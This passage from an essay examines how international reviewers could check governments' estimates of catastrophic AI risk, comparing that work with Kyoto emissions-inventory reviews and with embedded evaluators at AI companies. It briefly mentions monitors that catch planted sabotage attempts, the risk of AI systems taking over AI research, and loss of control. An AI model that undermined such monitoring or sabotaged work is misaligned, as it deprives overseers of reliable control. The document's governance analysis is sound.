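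Reviewers would need to pay more attention to disagreement among experts than they do in an inventory review. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The median is 0.1 per cent, the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is 0.25 per cent, and the ordinary average is 2.2 per cent. A government could choose between figures that differ by a factor of 22 using the same five answers. Reviewers could insist that it follow an agreed rule for combining answers and publish all five.

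Jackson and colleagues describe ways to test a risk model without waiting for a catastrophe. One is to change an input and see how much the result changes. The government should then pay for better evidence about the inputs that affect the result most, such as AI's effect on the chance of success. Another is to test one part of the model. If the government assumed that AI raises beginners' success at some step from 30 to 40 per cent, and a trial with volunteers found 60 per cent, reviewers would have a strong objection.

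The experts at the workshop behind that paper also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each and their confidence in it. A review team could use the list to check whether a new AI system or a new kind of attack had made any of the assumptions out of date.

Two governments could estimate the risk at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 and both pass all these checks. Reviewers might find one estimate more plausible, and their opinion might be useful, but it would be another forecast rather than a correction. They would need to state this clearly, because readers could easily take "no problems found" as support for a government's estimate.

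### Evidence that companies and governments keep private

When Slovakia reported emissions from its fishing boats as "not occurring", reviewers could look up its fish production in UN statistics. They could also compare its emission factors with those of about 40 other countries. An AI review team would have much less outside data to check an estimate against. Developers hold the test results and know how well their safeguards work, while governments hold many of the attack records and know the weak points in their own defences.

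Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Testing a finished AI system from outside is a poor substitute for access to that information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a system internally long before releasing it, and that the risk often depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the system.

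Some of the evidence for reviewing a state's estimate is public. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check states' nuclear programmes, including a database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software adds new items twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each one by hand. Krawec considers a similar database for AI highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from any state or developer. It might show reviewers that a state had left out an incident or an AI system, but it would not contain confidential test results.

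### Assessors inside AI companies

The closest working example of such a review comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In that year's pilot review, both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence METR used to review a later report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

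METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI systems will take over AI research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The two organisations also differed over wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anyone with the private report could repeat that calculation. METR's agreement that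 the risk was low is a judgement, though one made by people who had seen evidence the public had not.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

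A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
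| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the company may remove | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Rule on publication | The company has no veto over conclusions | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

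The last restriction on Transluce is serious, because a company's most capable system may be one it has not released. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and may tell the public if redactions affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

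All these assessors review companies that invited them. A government's estimate would have to combine evidence from several companies with secret information about attackers and defences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a step towards such an estimate, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But all four are American, and the United States would be very unlikely to let experts nominated by China read about weaknesses in the companies' security.

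Foreign reviewers would therefore probably have to rely on a domestic assessor for the most sensitive evidence. The workshop participants favoured disclosure in levels, with general findings for a wide audience and detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. With only the general findings, a foreign team could check the list of scenarios and the structure of the calculation, but it would have to take many of the inputs on trust.

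Access is also of limited use if the claims are too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks AI companies' current claims about losing control of their systems are too vague. Cotra, who works at METR, wants assessors to focus on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the assessors too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify specific safety claims. Assessors could do this for a claim such as "our monitors caught 95 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage", but not for "the risk is very low". A common table of inputs would at least require states to make more claims that can be checked.

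### Counting chips

Research on verifying AI agreements is more optimistic, mainly because it concentrates on computing hardware. Developers need specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres today but probably could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust, where they could check computations without revealing secrets. The paper deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread the training of a large model over many small sites.

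Krawec describes a simpler tool, a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give to the IAEA. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

Inspectors could use a list like this to look for undeclared training runs. A data centre with 100,000 chips can supply 876 million chip-hours a year. If the declared training runs and other work add up to 600 million, inspectors can ask what happened to the other 276 million. The chips may have been idle, or the developer may have trained an undeclared system. Inventory reviewers similarly compare a country's fuel supply with the fuel its sectors report burning.

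These inspectors would check facts about the present or the past. A complete account of the chips could show that a state had declared all its large training runs, which would help reviewers judge completeness. But reviewers would learn almost nothing from it about whether an attacker using an AI system trained in one of those runs succeeds 0.1 or 1 per cent of the time.

Openness can also make a state less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the central political challenge for some agreements. A detailed risk estimate could be more dangerous to share than a count of chips, because the estimate shows which attacks are most likely to work. Harack and colleagues think states can already share knowledge of AI risks verifiably, provided the state supplying the knowledge accepts that the recipient might misuse it.

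### Filling a blank with a cautious default

Under the Kyoto Protocol, reviewers could replace a missing estimate with their own and multiply it by up to 1.37. If reviewers of AI risk had the same power and a state wrote "not estimated" for engineered pathogens, they would use a default estimate of the expected harm and raise it.

As with the Kyoto adjustments, this would give states a reason to produce their own estimates. A state that thought a scenario too sensitive to describe could still leave the cell blank and accept the higher figure. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss such substitutes, but they argue that limits on risk may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, which gives the idea some indirect support.

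The difficulty is in choosing the penalty. Kyoto's factors came from the 75th percentile of a lognormal curve. The table extends the same curve to wider ranges, with every figure given as a multiple of the median:

| Top of the 95 per cent range | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Kyoto's 40 per cent band) | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 48 | 16 |
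| 1,000 | 11 | 330 | 500 |

If negotiators had chosen the 95th percentile instead of the 75th in the Kyoto band, the substitute estimate would have risen by less than a fifth. If the range reaches 100 times the median, the same choice raises the estimate almost tenfold. There is no scientific reason to prefer either percentile, and the median would itself be an expert's guess.

Kyoto's rule would also no longer produce a cautious estimate. When the top of the range is 100 times the median, the average harm is 16 times the median, because a few very bad possibilities raise the average. A reviewer following the rule would insert 4.9 times the median, which understates the expected harm. A state that knew its own risk was average would then get a lower figure by leaving the cell blank than by reporting its risk. A factor of 48 would avoid this, but the substitute could then be far larger than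 every other number in the table.

The penalty would also have little force, because states have no Kyoto-style targets for AI risk and no trading rights to lose. Governments could refuse to buy AI systems from states with incomplete tables, but that would require a second agreement.

Reviewers could instead print a wide range beside the blank and leave that range out of the total. Readers would see that the state had not shown the risk to be zero, and nobody would have to defend a particular factor.

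Legal protection might do more to encourage disclosure. The workshop participants worried that anyone who revealed a dangerous scenario before a defence existed could be sued or have their reputation damaged. They suggested protecting people who report such dangers in good faith.

### Few states and few reviewers

Only a few states host frontier developers, so there would be few reviews. Pulles puts an in-country inventory review at 150 working days, so reviewing ten states a year would take about seven full-time people. But AI reviews take longer. Six people at Apollo Research will spend about 500 working days over four months on one kind of risk at one company.

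Many of the people qualified to do this work have ties to the developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw, and adds that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's finding that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold shows that it sometimes disagrees with the company, but not that it could make the company do anything.

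Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The workshop participants thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning assessors at random, but that requires more than a handful of organisations to choose from.

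International review would make the shortage of experts worse. Under the rules for greenhouse-gas inventories, reviewers should not be nationals of the state under review. If the same rule applied to a review of the United States' estimate of AI risk, it would exclude many of the people who have worked on frontier systems. Experts nominated by other governments would have interests of their own, since a rival government might want to exaggerate the danger and an allied one might want to play it down.

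### Estimates that go out of date

An inventory arrives more than 15 months after the end of the latest year it covers, and by the time Slovakia's 2022 review was published, the delay had reached 27 months. On the same schedule, a review published in December 2026 would describe the AI systems of September 2024.

Company reviews are already much faster. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, less than four months later, though the review covered only one section of Anthropic's report. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

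States could review different parts on different schedules. A yearly review might be enough for the method and the national institution, which change slowly. Test results and safeguards would need another review whenever a developer began to use a much more capable system, even one it had not released.

States would also have much less time to dispute an estimate. The Kyoto timetable for a disputed estimate ran to 43 weeks from the inventory's due date. If states reported quarterly, three more reports would appear before a dispute of that length ended.
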